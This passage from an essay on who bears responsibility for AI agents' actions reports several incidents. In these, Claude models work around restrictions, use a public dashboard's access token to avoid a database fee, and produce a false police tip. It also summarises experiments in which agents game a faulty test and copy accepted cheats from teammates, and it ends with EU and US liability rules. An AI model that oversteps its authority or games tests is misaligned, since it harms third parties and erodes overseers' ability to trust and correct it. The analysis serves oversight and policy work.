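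For an agent visiting random pages on the live internet, a list of permitted actions seems much safer than a list of forbidden ones, which allows anything its author forgot to include. A list of permitted actions will block some harmless ones, but people notice because the task stops. Such a list could have let the model read pages and fill in forms, for example, while leaving the final click to a person.

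The delay is a separate problem. Anthropic could later reconstruct what the model had written, so records evidently existed, but nobody acted on them for ten weeks. If an agent with the same gap in its instructions did 100 tasks a day, it would complete 7,200 before anyone noticed. An organisation that keeps records therefore also has to decide who reads them, how soon, and which actions should trigger an alert.

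In another case, a researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model took an access token (a digital key) from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The database accepted the token, but nobody entitled to waive the fee had done so. A deployer cannot assume that other organisations' systems will stop its agents from exceeding their authority.

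Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The police tip does not fit that explanation well, since no restriction was blocking the task. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

Anthropic both developed and deployed the model, so it responded in both roles. As the developer, it is changing the model's training. As the deployer, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. It also built software that blocked all the described cases in tests. It acknowledged that training alone is not yet sufficient, although it could benefit from claiming otherwise.

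By Anthropic's own assessment, the cases had minimal real-world impact. The police learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for independent verification, as Bot Mutiny reports.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Good limits on each agent may not be enough when agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer and so failed correct code. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as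 cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing the expected answer into its code.

Vaid found that 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When teams with an empty record did not receive it, 4 of 68 agents cheated. The sentence was true, and a manager might easily say something similar to a new employee.

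Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. Several obvious remedies worked only partly:

- An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.
- A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
- When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if it had already labelled the cheat as accepted.

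Cheating could also carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. On a second problem, all the agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

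The most useful finding for managers is that rejecting bad work does not undo its effects if other agents can still see it. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the decision to accept it. Starting a fresh agent for each new task also looks like an easy precaution. Whether deleting rejected work from the record would help is still untested.

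All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often one would arise by itself in a real company. It is also unclear whether agents in other offices would copy an overpayment as readily as a line of code. If an insurer's agents did so when consulting past decisions, one overpaid claim marked "approved" might become a precedent for hundreds more.

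The experiments also bear on who is responsible, because they suggest that deployers and developers can both affect how often an agent cheats. Deployers choose the wording and labels in the set-up, and changing one sentence or label greatly changed how often the same model cheated. Different models also behaved very differently in the same set-up, and only developers can train the models, though deployers can choose between them. After one accepted cheat, the rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for its gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test all 84 times.

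That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A deployer needs to test agents in the arrangement it plans to use, because a developer's results for agents working alone would have given little warning of the 94%.

### European and American rules

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives duties to both the developer and the deployer of a "high-risk" system. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must manage risks in the design, write documentation, and make it possible for people to oversee the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

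An employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system on them at work. The high-risk list includes software that screens job applicants, evaluates employees' performance, or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. It does not include an agent that takes over a clerk's power to approve refunds, even though such an agent may change the clerk's job far more. Other laws may fill part of the gap. German employers, for example, already need their works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

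Under the Act, a deployer can also become a provider. A firm that buys a general office agent and instructs it to rank job applicants has given the agent a high-risk purpose, so the firm takes on the provider's duties even though it wrote none of the software. The Act thus treats choosing an agent's purpose as part of making the product.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

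The EU's compensation rules come closer to treating agents as artefacts. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers injury, property damage and lost data but excludes purely financial losses, so a traveller in Moffatt's position could not use it to recover an air fare.

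In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. It had not become law by early December 2026.

The false police tip resembles what the draft describes, since the action was unintended and the police had no connection with Anthropic's test. The shoe shop's loss is less likely to qualify because it fell on the deployer. Moffatt's case is between the two, and would depend on whether a wrong answer counts as an action and whether a deployer's customer counts as a third party.

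### Whether the organisational view excuses developers

If agents are mainly a way of organising work, a developer can answer every complaint by blaming the customer's set-up. This objection is serious, partly because developers often know things that deployers cannot. Suppose an agent ignores its spending limit once in every 1,000 payments, and 10,000 shops each use it for 1,000 payments a month. Each shop sees about one odd payment a month and probably blames its own settings. Only the developer can see all of the roughly 10,000 errors and recognise a fault in the product.

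Treating agents only as artefacts creates the opposite excuse. The shoe shop could blame the developer for €8,000 in refunds that resulted from its own ambiguous policy, so it would have less reason to write the next policy carefully.

The organisation that uses an agent and the developer that built it can share responsibility for what it does. After a lorry crash, investigators can blame the haulage company for making the driver work too long and the manufacturer for weak brakes. Likewise, describing an agent as part of an organisation does not imply that its developer built it well.

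How the law shares responsibility matters a great deal, however. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost customers €100,000 a year. The developer can halve the harm by spending €20,000 on a fix, and the deployer can halve it by spending €15,000 on checks. If both act, the harm falls to €25,000. The table assumes that each side takes its precaution only if doing so saves it money, and that the two sides cannot negotiate.

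| Who pays for the harm | Who takes precautions | Harm that remains | Harm plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | €50,000 | €70,000 |
| Deployer | Deployer | €50,000 | €65,000 |
| Each pays half | Only one of them | €50,000 | €65,000 or €70,000 |
| Whoever skipped its own precaution | Both | €25,000 | €60,000 |

Splitting the cost of harm equally works no better than making one side pay it all. Once one side has taken a precaution, a second precaution would prevent another €25,000 of harm, but whoever paid for it would save only half of that, €12,500, which is less than either precaution costs. Giving each side its own duty and making it pay if it neglects that duty is more effective. The AI Act partly does this by listing separate duties for providers and deployers.

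That rule also has a weakness, because the customers bear the remaining €25,000 loss if both sides have been careful. Legislators who dislike this result can make one side pay for any remaining harm, as the Product Liability Directive does with manufacturers of defective products.

A large deployer could also partly solve the problem by contract. A bank that answers for all the harm would gain by paying the developer €20,000 for a fix that saves it €25,000. A small shop has to accept the developer's standard terms, so it can't make such a deal.

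Customers can seldom tell whether the deployer or the developer was careless. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer but no way of knowing whether the fault lay in the software or in the information the airline had given it. If customers can claim from the deployer, they don't have to find out, and the deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer. This works less well when the deployer is a small business and the developer is one of the largest companies in the world.
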